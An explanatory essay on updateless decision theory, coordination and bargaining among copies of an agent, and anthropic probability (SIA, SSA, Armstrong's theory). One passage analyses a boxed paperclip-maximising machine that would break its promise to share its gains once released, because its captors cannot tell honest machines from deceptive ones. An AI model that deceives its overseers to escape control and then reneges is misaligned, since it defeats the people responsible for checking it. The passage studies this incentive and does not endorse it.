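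The agent could define its values before it knows which copy it will be. If it expects to be any of them with equal probability and wants only its own benefit, its best policy is the one with the highest total benefit for all the copies. It would then choose the same policy as an agent that cared about every copy equally. This holds only until it learns which copy it is, so a commitment to UDT would have to bind it after that point.

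"Selfish" may also be too vague for the question to have one answer. In ordinary life, each person has one body and one continuous future, so nobody has to decide which of these they care about. *Anthropic decision theory* distinguishes a selfishness based on the "psychological approach" to personal identity from a "physically selfish" kind, and notes that they lead to different decisions. For example, there might be a history in which the machine in room 1 never existed and only its duplicate in room 2 did. An agent from room 1 could regard the duplicate as itself if it took the psychological view, but if it took the physical view, it would say that it doesn't exist in that history and has nothing at stake there.

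UDT can use a person's values once they specify who counts in every possible history, and by how much. Everyday selfishness doesn't specify this. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person who filled in the gaps would still have their original values, and decision theory alone seems unlikely to settle it.

### Whether taking the unit is a mistake

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the copy that takes the single unit. Its earlier self would have gained from a binding commitment but didn't make one, and by the copy's current values, 1 unit is better than none. On this view, the earlier self made a mistake by not committing, but the copy's choice is rational. A critic would need to show that something is wrong with the copy's values, and it isn't enough that the earlier self would have preferred the copy to have different ones.

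The usual reply is that an agent that could change such values would do so as soon as it foresaw the copying. A designer who gives an AI indexical values should therefore expect it either to remove them or to lose by keeping them. This reply is stronger for software than for humans, who can't edit their values at will or be sure that a resolution will hold. It is also mainly relevant to people choosing how to build an agent. A copy that already has the offer can accept that its earlier self should have acted differently and still take the unit.

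The reply also assumes that an agent can judge what its successors will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, which researchers call "tiling". Earlier work considered agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does because of Löb's theorem, which implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The paper sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, including several versions of UDT.

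A designer may have selfish reasons for leaving the problem in place. A comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagines two people who each design an AI. The AIs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code, and each designer receives whatever their AI scores. The commenter didn't think it irrational for humans to defect in such a game. If it isn't, the designers should make their AIs defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise general decision rule.

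The commenter disliked exceptions and tried replacing the whole rule with "do what my creator would want me to do". Someone else named this "pass the buck" decision theory. It solves some problems neatly, but an AI following it treats its copies only as well as its creator would have wanted. If two designers each take the other's choice as fixed and want fuel only for themselves, both AIs will grab it. Designers can produce this conflict even if they know a second machine exists.

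The case for self-modification is less straightforward when the copies arose separately in distant regions, because they have no common ancestor to make one commitment for both. But if one copy widens its values while their memories and observations are still the same, the other does too, because they run the same program. Both will then already be committed when their observations start to differ.

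The program has a reason to make this change only if it gives some weight to the possibility that it has copies. An agent whose world model contains only one instance of its program would expect to gain nothing from caring about others, so it would keep its original values. Its designers' assumption that it was the only one would then have caused the problem and removed the agent's reason to fix it in time.

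## How copies divide tasks and resources, and how alike they must be

Copies that know about each other and want the same thing can still fail when a job requires them to act differently. If two repair robots both go to the same leak, a second leak goes unrepaired. The first version of UDT can't reliably divide such work between copies, because it chooses an output only for the input it has received. LessWrong's article on the theory credits Dai himself with noticing this fault.

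### One input at a time

In Dai's case, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Both run the same program S and want to maximize their total winnings.

Copy 1 receives the input "1". To judge the output A, it has to work out what S would return on "2" if S returned A on "1". If it concludes that S would also return A on "2", then by the same reasoning B on "1" would go with B on "2", so both letters look worthless. If it concludes that S would return the opposite letter on "2", both letters look equally good. Either way the copy is indifferent, so it uses an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first letter alphabetically, and returns A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

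The first version can succeed if its "mathematical intuition", the subroutine that estimates the consequences of each output, happens to produce suitable estimates. Suppose it predicts with certainty that S returns A on "1" and B on "2", and that changing either output would not affect the other. Copy 1 then calculates that A earns $10 and B earns nothing, so it returns A. Copy 2 returns B by similar reasoning, and the estimates prove correct. But they would also prove correct with A and B swapped. These are the only two sets of estimates that are certain, correct, and still correct when someone alters one output by hand. A designer who writes one of them into the program has solved this problem for the program and will have to do the same for the next problem. A general-purpose subroutine would have no basis for assigning certainty to either set.

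Choosing separately for each input can also leave copies stuck with a poor result, as happened to the CDT agents in the pump houses. If the pump houses were numbered and each copy assumed the other would leave its valve shut, both valves would stay shut even under the first version of UDT.

Years earlier, Dai (2002) had described a related difficulty in a mailing-list message. Two copies of one person, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2. If A chooses 1, the person wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise a good television. With invented figures, suppose the good television is worth 10 by itself, the worse one 9, the stereo 7, two televisions together 12, and a good television and a stereo together 17. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, and counts only the prize its own choice brings, values option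 1 at 8.5 and option 2 at 9.5. Both copies therefore choose 2 and the person wins two televisions, worth 12, when both choosing 1 would have won prizes worth 17. Dai concluded that he had forgotten to apply game theory, which even copies with the same preferences need when their decisions interact.

The first version of UDT chooses correctly in the television case. Neither copy knows which one it is, so both have the same input, and the program compares 17 with 12. UDT loses this advantage in the later case, where the copies receive different numbers, because S on "1" and S on "2" are different calculations.

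### The whole map at once

Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, is to choose a whole policy before looking at the input. In McAllister's formal statement, the program works out the same kind of sum as the first version, but for every possible map f from inputs to outputs, with M(f, E) as the probability of the histories E under that map:

Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The program picks the map with the largest sum before it reads its input X. It then returns the output that the map assigns to X. If it stores the map, it never has to repeat the calculation.

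With two inputs and two letters there are four maps.

| Map | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |

The maps AB and BA are equally good, so the copies need a way to choose the same one. If copy 1 followed AB and copy 2 followed BA, both would return A and they would get $0. A rule such as "take whichever comes first in the list" prevents this, because both copies build the list in the same order and apply the rule before they read their numbers. The rule "take the map that gives me A" would fail, because copy 1 would choose AB and copy 2 would choose BA. The copies also shared the alphabetical rule in the first version, but it chose between letters rather than maps.

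The number of policies grows very quickly. An agent that sees one bit at each of ten steps, and chooses between two actions before each bit, can find itself in 1,023 situations. It therefore has 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. No shortcut works in every case, because an environment could reward one of these policies and punish all the others.

In many environments, an agent can choose its output for each input separately and still arrive at the best policy. The walker with the umbrella, for instance, can choose separately for each kind of morning. An agent needs to search whole maps from inputs to outputs only when the value of its output on one input depends on its outputs on others, as it does when copies have to divide work among themselves.

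### Copies with nothing to tell them apart

Now suppose Omega doesn't number the copies. They have the same memories and see the same room, so S receives the same input for both and returns the same output. Both choose A or both choose B, and either way they get nothing. UDT1.1 doesn't help, because a map from a single input to an output can assign only one choice.

Randomizing can help if each copy's result is independent of the other's. S can return the instruction "toss a coin and choose A on heads". If each copy chooses A with probability p, their letters differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. They then differ half the time, so each copy gets $5 on average. A pseudo-random number generator that starts from the same seed in both machines would not help, because both copies would get the same letter.

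A coin toss, like a number on the wall, gives each copy a new observation. Omega made sure the numbers were different, but two coins can land the same way. Copies that arose by coincidence in distant regions have nobody to number them, so they have to rely on chance or on some difference in their surroundings that each can recognise and interpret in the same way.

Copies would easily win the opposite game, in which they must choose the same letter. Swapping the names of one player's options matters for exact copies, although game theorists usually regard the two games as one because this swap turns either into the other. Suppose an engineer secretly reverses the wires behind one of the two panels, so that pressing A there registers as B. The copies can now win the game that requires different letters by pressing the same button, without knowing whose panel the engineer changed.

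Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game that rewards two players for choosing differently, although they can't. Both get 0 if they both choose option 1, 1 if they both choose option 2, and 2 if they choose differently. They are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings in a deterministic universe, and they know it. Because they must choose alike, option 2 is better and earns each of them 1. But a CDT agent that expects its duplicate to choose option 2 will calculate that option 1 would earn it 2, and will lean towards option 1. It should then expect its duplicate to lean the same way, which makes option 2 look better again. If the players could roll independent dice, they could each choose option 1 a third of the time and average 4/3, but in Schwarz's universe the duplicates' dice would also land alike.

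The same arithmetic applies to larger jobs. Suppose n indistinguishable copies have n sites to repair, and a second copy at a site adds nothing. If each picks a site at random, any given site stays empty only if all n copies pick another one, so the average share of sites they cover is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

| Copies and sites | No labels, no chance | Independent random choice | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
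| 2 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

The share of sites covered by random choice approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Favouring some sites over others would lower this share, because extra probability adds less to a site that a copy is already likely to choose. Random choice works much less well if the job is worthless unless every site has a copy. Two copies then succeed half the time, three succeed 22% of the time, and ten succeed about once in 2,800 attempts.

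Computer scientists meet this problem when identical processors in a network have to elect a leader. In one method, two processors each toss ten coins, write the results as a ten-digit binary number and exchange numbers. The processor with the smaller number takes the first role and the other takes the second. If the numbers are equal, each tosses another coin to pick a role. They draw the same number once in 1,024 attempts and then pick the same role half the time, so the method fails once in 2,048 attempts. If Dai's unnumbered copies could do this, each would average just under $10.

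Communication helps here only because the copies' coin flips differ. Exact copies without independent chance would send the same message at the same moment, so each could predict the message it would receive from the one it was about to send. The shape of a network can sometimes replace the coins. If three processors are connected in a line, the middle one can identify itself because it has two neighbours. Copies outside one another's observable regions have no network, so they are limited to the shares in the table's second-to-last column.

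These limits apply to resources as well as tasks. Two indistinguishable copies can split ten units of fuel evenly by returning the same output, but they can't split a single battery. Suppose a copy that takes the battery alone gets 8, but if both grab it, they damage it and get 1 each. Numbered copies that care about the total can use the map "1 takes it, 2 leaves it" and get 8. Without numbers, their best option is for each to grab it with probability 4/7, which yields an average total of about 4.6.

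If the copies are selfish, reading the numbers can reverse their preferences, just as being copied reversed the egoist's. Before reading them, each copy expects 4 from the map, but afterward copy 2 expects nothing from leaving the battery and 1 from grabbing it.

### Copies that are almost alike

So far both copies have had the same code and as much time as they needed. Two machines running the same code can return different outputs if one is faster. Suppose a program checks the maps in the order AA, BB, AB, BA and, when its time runs out, follows the best map it has found, taking the earlier one in a tie. The slow machine has time to check only two maps and chooses AA, while the fast one checks all four and chooses AB. If the slow machine is copy 1, they return A and B and happen to win, but if it is copy 2, they both return A and lose.

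Giving both machines the slower one's time limit would make them choose the same map again, but here they would both choose AA and always lose. The fast machine would do better if it worked out that the slow one returns A on either number, and then returned B itself. To do this, it would have to know the other machine's code and time limit, and recognize that the two are no longer making a single choice.

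Different observations cause less trouble for UDT1.1, which can assign an output to each in advance. But this assumes that the program can be cleanly separated from its input. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* distinguishes a person, whose reasoning includes what they have felt and seen, from the shorter decision algorithm that a predictor looks at. On that view, an instance with different observations is not a true copy of the person, though it may run the same algorithm. The separation is also unclear for a machine that learns. If experience changes how it estimates consequences or which maps it considers, two machines that started out identical may no longer select the same map.

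Two agents can run different code without weakening the link between them, since Dai's theory also counts routines other than S that always return the same output as S. According to *Anthropic decision theory*, even agents that calculate different probabilities, because they use different rules for reasoning about their own location, may still always make the same decision.

Most near copies are neither provably equivalent nor independent, so an agent facing one has to estimate how strongly their choices are linked. In the twins' game, keeping earns a player $10 and sending gives the other player $100. Let a be the probability that the other player sends if the agent sends, and b the probability that the other player sends if the agent keeps. If the agent wants only its own money, its expected earnings are 100a dollars from sending and 10 + 100b dollars from keeping, so it should send if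 a exceeds b by more than 0.1. For exact twins, a is 1 and b is 0, but sending can be worthwhile even when the link between the players' choices is fairly weak.

Other games require a stronger link between the machines' choices. In the contest over ten units of fuel, sharing is worth 5a and grabbing is worth 1 + 8b, where a is now the probability that the other machine shares if this one shares, and b is the probability that it shares if this one grabs. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, sharing is worth 4.5 and grabbing 1.8, so sharing is better. If a stays at 0.9 but b is 0.5, grabbing is better because it is worth 5.

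How often two agents have agreed in the past doesn't determine a and b. A rock with "send" painted on it will match the choice of every agent that sends, but it would also "send" to an agent that kept, so a and b are both 1 and the agent should keep its $10. The right choice depends on how much the other's act would change if the agent's own act were different. People who accept this still disagree about how to define that dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph of which facts depend on the output of the agent's decision function, and then imagine changing that output. According to LessWrong's article, Soares recalls that Dai doesn't endorse this and would rather condition on the agent's action, using a probability distribution that includes uncertainty about logical facts.

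A seemingly simpler test is shared ancestry, which would count two agents as linked if both descended from one earlier agent that could have planned for both. This suits copies made from a single original, but it excludes copies that arose separately, even exact ones. It also draws a sharp line where there seems to be none, since two agents with a 99% chance of a common ancestor would have to count as either fully linked or not linked at all.

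Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets aside the question of how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other, but explains why it is difficult. If each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, neither can work out the probabilities of the other's choices first and then choose. Working out those probabilities already involves some of the choosing, because the other agent is trying to predict the same reasoning. Exact copies avoid this circularity because their outputs match whatever they decide, but near copies' outputs aren't guaranteed to match.

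A designer could give every machine the same values and let them coordinate as strangers with a common goal would, without relying on them to reason alike. That seems sensible for machines that can talk to each other. Machines too far apart to talk would still need some way to expect the same plan from one another, and it isn't clear what that would be.

### The same decision rule with different values

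Sometimes the agents reason alike but want different things. Suppose two agents must each choose C or D. If they choose the same letter, they get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each would rather be the one who chooses D, and the link between their decisions doesn't settle which of them will. Dai had hoped that agents who took such links into account would reach a good and fair result without further help. He had already come to doubt this because of his example of numbered copies, in which the links weren't enough even for two copies with the same values. He suggested that designers might instead have to specify a fair way of merging different preferences.

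Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents in regions too far apart to affect one another could still benefit by pursuing each other's goals. An agent that pursues a distant agent's goals gets evidence that similar agents are pursuing its own. This works only if the agents care about what happens in other regions and their decisions are correlated strongly enough. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem in which the agents cannot make each other offers.

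In his example, adapted from one by Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so x units spent in one place give him √(2x). If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

Suppose instead that each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4, so both are better off. The trade works because Bob's first few units do more for his goal in Alice's region than his last few do in his own. Both gain as long as each spends between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob's goal. Alice would like the amount to be near 1.25, where she gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing, while Bob would like it near 2.5, where he gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing.

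Treutlein proves that to reach a result that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum of the players' utilities. Giving Bob's utility twice the weight of Alice's produces the result with x = 2. Equal weights would set x at 0.5 and leave Bob with 2, less than he had without cooperation. Treutlein also argues against rescaling everyone's utility functions to a common standard and adding them up, since this can leave some participants worse off than if they had never joined.

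He suggests that the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In this example, x is about 1.85, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.84. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who can't communicate might each expect the others to think of it. This expectation gives them a reason to aim for it, though a weaker one than the certainty that exact copies have.

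The equilibrium concept Treutlein uses for linked decisions, dependency equilibrium, doesn't pick out a single bargain either. In a dependency equilibrium, the players have a joint belief about everyone's acts, and each act they might take has the best expected utility given what that act indicates about the others. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes every player better off than ordinary non-cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Linked decisions therefore allow a bargain, but every mutually beneficial value of x remains possible.

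Failing to agree on x may do little harm here. If Alice carries out her part of the plan with x = 1.25 and Bob carries out his with x = 2.5, Alice gets 8.75 + 2.5 = 11.25 and Bob gets about 3.82. Both still do better than without cooperation, because neither can damage what the other does at home. However, each can doubt whether the other exists.

Suppose two kinds of agent are scattered across many regions, and each agent spends one unit of a resource with square-root returns. If each kind thinks half of the others are the opposite kind, the best symmetrical trade leaves both about 41% better off. If each thinks only a quarter are, they gain about 5%. The gain falls steeply because each kind expects less help and also finds it worthwhile to give less. With logarithmic returns, Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly. If an agent is certain that all the others are its own kind, it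 gains nothing from trade. Exact copies with an impersonal goal are in this position, so they can benefit from dividing tasks but don't need to bargain.

When there are more than two kinds of agent, some may do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller one. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can be unstable in this way, and that two players who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Whether any stable arrangement exists depends partly on how a group that breaks away expects outsiders to react. Agents who can't communicate would therefore have to guess both which group they belong to and what it has agreed.

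### Whether updatelessness settles the bargain

Being updateless does not necessarily let very capable agents avoid such problems, although people sometimes expect it to. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have wanted beforehand, but each agent chooses that plan from its own earlier point of view. Suppose two agents approach a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 5. If only one insists, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they collide and each gets 0.

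An agent that always gives way to anyone who has committed to insisting will never end up in a conflict where both insist, but others can exploit it by committing first. So it may want to commit before it learns anything about the other agent. If it thinks the other will give way with probability q, insisting is worth 8q and giving way is worth 2 + 3q, so it insists if q is above 0.4. If both agents start with q = 0.5, each commits because that is the best policy by its own prior, and both get 0.

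*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the trouble in terms of the order in which agents decide. A UDT agent in effect decides before other agents do, which helps it against agents that respond to its decision. But two UDT agents have to decide at the same time, without seeing each other's decisions. Agents that update also have to guess what others will do, but they can use past experience to improve their guesses.

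Defenders of UDT object that this makes updatelessness sound like a refusal to learn. A UDT agent can choose a policy that responds to whatever it learns, and it never needs to avoid information because it will use it only in ways it approved beforehand. That is fair, but the agent still has to decide in advance which facts should change its behaviour. If it yields to another agent's commitment, others can exploit that, but refusing to yield may bring it into conflict with an agent that was never going to yield either. Which risk is worse depends on its prior, and agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies.

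An agent can do better than always giving way if it insists with probability 0.4 against an agent that has committed to insisting. The committed agent then gets 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it would have had if both had given way, so an agent that can predict this has no reason to commit. Against an agent that commits without predicting this, the policy yields only 1.2 on average, whereas always giving way would yield 2. The policy is worth having if enough of the other agents can predict it, which again depends on the prior.

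Fairness might give the agents a common reference point. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that excessive demands are usually riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But it argues that some agents may still make excessive demands, because they expect to gain more by exploiting others than they lose in conflict. Greater intelligence doesn't clearly help. It makes an agent better at finding agreements, but it also makes its opponents better at finding ways around them, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

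Exact copies that receive the same input can still cross the bridge despite this objection. Neither can commit to insisting in the hope that the other will give way, because whatever one does, both do. Both giving way yields 5 and both insisting yields 0, so they give way. The objection applies once the agents' programs, priors or values differ, and it becomes more serious as the link between their decisions weakens.

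### Why a shared decision rule does not make agents generous

A UDT agent cooperates with its twin because this gets it more of what it values. It keeps its $10 when it meets the rock marked "send", and it would also keep the money if it met a helpless person whose behaviour didn't depend on its own. Some people draw the more hopeful conclusion from the twins' game that UDT agents will be kind to one another, or even to everyone, but the game doesn't show this.

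Suppose people have locked up a machine that wants only paperclips and are considering releasing it in return for half of everything it later controls. The machine has a reason to keep its promise only if they would have kept it locked up had it been going to cheat. If they can't tell an honest machine from a deceptive one and release it because the odds look good, it gets out either way. It would then gain nothing by keeping its promise and would give up half its paperclips. This is true even if it follows the same decision theory as they do, because their decision didn't depend enough on its own.

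One reply is that other agents may care how the machine treats those who can't respond. Suppose one in ten of the agents it plays the twins' game with are rocks marked "send", and the other nine send only to players that would send even to a rock. If the machine sends to everyone, it ends up with $100 each time. If it keeps its money when it meets a rock, it ends up with $110 in that game, but the other agents stop sending and it ends up with only $10 in each game with them, for an average of $20. With these proportions, it should send to rocks. The result depends on how common such principled agents are and how much they have to offer. If only one in twenty agents were principled and the rest were rocks, the machine would do better by keeping its money, averaging $105 instead of $100.

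## How copies should bet on how many of them there are

In the games so far, the copies knew how many of them there were. An agent in a large universe may not know this, because two theories can predict the same observations for it but imply different numbers of copies elsewhere. The agent then has to decide whether its own existence is evidence about how many copies it has, and how much to bet on the answer.

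### Evidence from one's own existence

Suppose a machine in a sealed building tosses a fair coin. On heads, it makes one copy of a woman and puts her in room 1. On tails, it makes two copies and puts one in room 1 and the other in room 2, which looks identical from inside. A copy wakes in one of the rooms, knowing this setup but not how the coin landed. This is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake the same woman once or twice and make her forget the earlier waking.

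Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like her they contain. Tails produces twice as many such women as heads, so she should give tails a probability of 2/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class. If that class contains only the women in the rooms, she was certain to find herself in a room however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

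The rules still give different answers if she learns that she is in room 1. Under SIA, the three possible situations (heads in room 1, tails in room 1 and tails in room 2) each had a probability of 1/3, so the probability of tails falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Under SSA, they had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Ordinary updating can't give 1/2 both before and after she learns the room number, though many people want to give that answer.

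Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would still have to decide whether to count runs or women. In 1,000 runs the coin lands tails about 500 times, but about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 women wake after tails. If every woman guesses tails, the guess is right in about half of the runs and for about two-thirds of the women.

Another problem with SSA is that its answer depends on the chosen class. If the class also includes 98 people outside the building, a random member has a 1/99 chance of being in one of the rooms on heads and a 2/100 chance on tails. That raises the probability of tails to about 66%, close to SIA's answer. SIA gives the same answer for any class that includes everyone she might be, but neither rule works if there are infinitely many observers.

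### A ticket that pays on tails

Each woman can now buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The women are exact copies, so either all of them buy or none do.

| Coin | Copies | Total gain if they buy | Average gain if they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −x | −x |
| Tails | 2 | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x |

A UDT agent gives heads and tails their original weights of one half. If it values the total gain, buying is worth

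½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive for any price below 2/3. If it values the average gain, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

which is positive only below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, the first agent buys and expects to gain 0.10, while the second refuses because it would expect to lose 0.10. They agree completely about the coin. They disagree about whether it is twice as good for two copies to win as for one.

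### Counting the copies twice

An agent that updates can also arrive at 2/3. A CDT agent that uses SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3 and considers only its own ticket, so buying is worth ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x. An EDT agent that uses SSA and values the total leaves tails at 1/2 but expects any other copy to buy if it does, so its calculation is the same as the updateless one.

The trouble comes when an agent uses SIA and also counts the winnings of its linked copies. Buying then seems to be worth

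⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x = 4/3 − 5x/3

so it will pay anything up to 4/5.

| Rule for self-locating belief | Highest price if the agent counts only its own ticket | Highest price if it counts its copies' tickets too |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

At a price of 0.75, this agent expects a gain of about 0.08. Yet its copies lose 0.75 on heads and gain 0.50 between them on tails, so before the toss it would have expected this policy to lose 0.125. Critics call this double counting, because the extra copy on tails raises both the probability the agent assigns to tails and the amount at stake there. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) compares it to mixing purple paint from two recipes, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works alone, but someone who follows both adds too much red.

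The same thing can happen when the number of copies doesn't depend on the bet. In an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, a gambler thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Suppose the universe contains many copies of the gambler, each with their own calculator. Updating on the report gives odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true. But 99 times as many copies see "true" if the statement is true, so a gambler who updates and also adds up the copies' winnings will risk almost $9,801 to win $1. Christiano thought the gambler should clearly bet at odds of 99 to 1.

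*SUDT*, a LessWrong post that sets out a simplified version of UDT, gives a larger case that involves no copying. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in 1,000. On heads, Omega asks everyone to name a side of the coin, and on tails it asks one person at random. It saves the world if everyone it asked named the side that came up, and otherwise destroys it. If everyone plans to say "tails", the world survives 999 times in 1,000. But each person is a million times more likely to be asked on heads than on tails, so someone who updates on being asked thinks heads is about a thousand times more likely than tails. If they also assume that everyone will reason as they do, they say "heads", and the world survives one time in 1,000.

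*SUDT* concludes that the updated probability may be right for satisfying curiosity about the coin but wrong for this calculation. A commenter disagreed, arguing that each person should take credit only for their share of a joint decision. On heads, each person would share the credit with 999,999 others, which makes "tails" the better answer again. Sharing credit also corrects the ticket price, since half the credit for two tickets is the credit for one, and the highest price falls from 4/5 to 2/3. But this remedy works by cancelling the update, so it doesn't explain why the agent should have used the updated probability in the first place.

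### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Different combinations of probability and decision rule lead to the same price, so nobody can work out a woman's probability for tails from her bets alone. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes doing without such probabilities. His theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, what the agent values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike.

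He derives its answers from three principles. First, an agent can commit her later selves to a decision, as long as they remember the commitment and share her preferences. Second, the right choice doesn't depend on how a problem came about, so copies that arose separately by coincidence should decide as if an earlier agent had planned for them. Third, agents should make the same decisions in any two problems that offer the same possible joint decisions with the same payoffs to each agent.

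Armstrong needs the last principle only for selfish agents, and it is the easiest to reject. A follower of CDT can object that the principle lets an agent treat her copies' choices as tied to her own. Armstrong replies that selfish agents, including followers of CDT, would want everyone else to obey it.

The principles lead to these prices for the ticket:

| What the woman values | Highest price |
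|---|---|
| An impersonal cause that the money serves | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | 1/2 |
| Her own welfare, if "she" means this body | 2/3 |
| Her own welfare, if "she" means anyone psychologically identical where she has no rival | 1/2 |

The two selfish prices come from physical and psychological selfishness. The two possible women are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, and only one exists on heads, with either equally likely. The cases "heads, only Sleeping Beauty", "heads, only Snow White" and "tails" therefore have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she has nothing at stake when only Snow White exists. Buying is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she also counts Snow White's loss when only Snow White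 exists. The value becomes −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is positive only when x is below 1/2.

On this approach, the dispute over whether tails has a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 becomes a difference in what people want. Choosing a class for SSA likewise becomes a question of whom the agent cares about. Suppose she values average welfare in a population that includes n people besides the copies. Her highest price is then 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 0.5 with nobody else, about 0.57 with one other person and about 0.65 with ten. It approaches 2/3 as the population grows, as SSA's probability did.

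Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. In that argument, SSA implies that humanity will probably die out soon, because someone drawn at random from all humans would be unlikely to come as early in a long history as we do. As an invented example, suppose 200 billion people will ever live if humanity survives some danger and 100 billion if it doesn't, and survival has probability 1/2. An agent who values average welfare can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. She prefers the coin ticket because it may pay out in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average twice as much. She gives survival and heads the same probability, though her choice could make an observer think she expected doom.

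Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings to handle agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the agents' possible joint decisions, and it is self-confirming if their believing it makes it true. In the contest over ten units of fuel, if two selfish machines both believe they will act alike, both will share, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will act differently, each expects nine units from grabbing and nothing from sharing, so both grab and the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT for anthropic problems. He doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory, and he sets aside the question of how different agents should divide their gains.

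### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment to show how absurd SIA can look. Physicists have two theories that fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times more observers than the other. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is true when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. By SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely, and the philosopher is willing to bet on it at those odds.

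The philosopher's argument requires the larger universe to contain more philosophers as well as more observers. If each universe contained only one person in the philosopher's position, the larger one would have a trillion times more observers, but any given observer would be a trillion times less likely to be that person, so the two effects would cancel. Suppose, then, that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion, all facing the same bet, which pays $1 if the universe is the larger one and costs L dollars if it is the smaller.

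A philosopher who follows anthropic decision theory gives each universe a probability of one half. If the philosopher values the total, the bet has an expected value of half a trillion dollars minus half of L, so it is worth taking for any L below a trillion dollars. If the philosopher values the average, it is worth taking only for L below one dollar. So someone can accept the extreme bet without claiming to know which theory is true. Armstrong thinks accepting it is therefore no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility when a result has a small probability and enormous value.

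He also holds that a selfish philosopher would bet only at even odds, and so would not seem presumptuous. By his own account of selfishness, this is true only of the psychological kind. If the one philosopher in the smaller universe is picked at random from the trillion possible ones, a philosopher who cares only about one body has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing there and losing the bet. In the larger universe, that body certainly exists and wins $1. Such a philosopher would therefore also accept any L below a trillion.

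A philosopher who values the total also keeps betting against good evidence, which many people find the hardest part of the story to accept. Suppose the physicists' experiment gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it indicates the smaller universe. In that universe, the lone philosopher almost certainly sees this result. In the larger universe, about a million of the trillion philosophers see it by mistake. A policy of betting on the larger universe even after this result therefore wins about a million dollars there, and is worthwhile for any L below about a million.

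The same reasoning applies to choices that don't look like bets. Suppose each philosopher can save $1 by skipping a safety test, but skipping it will kill one person if the universe is the smaller one. In the larger universe, skipping the test saves a trillion dollars in total. Whether skipping it is acceptable depends on whether a trillion small savings, each to a different person, can outweigh a death, which is an ethical question that anthropic decision theory doesn't answer.

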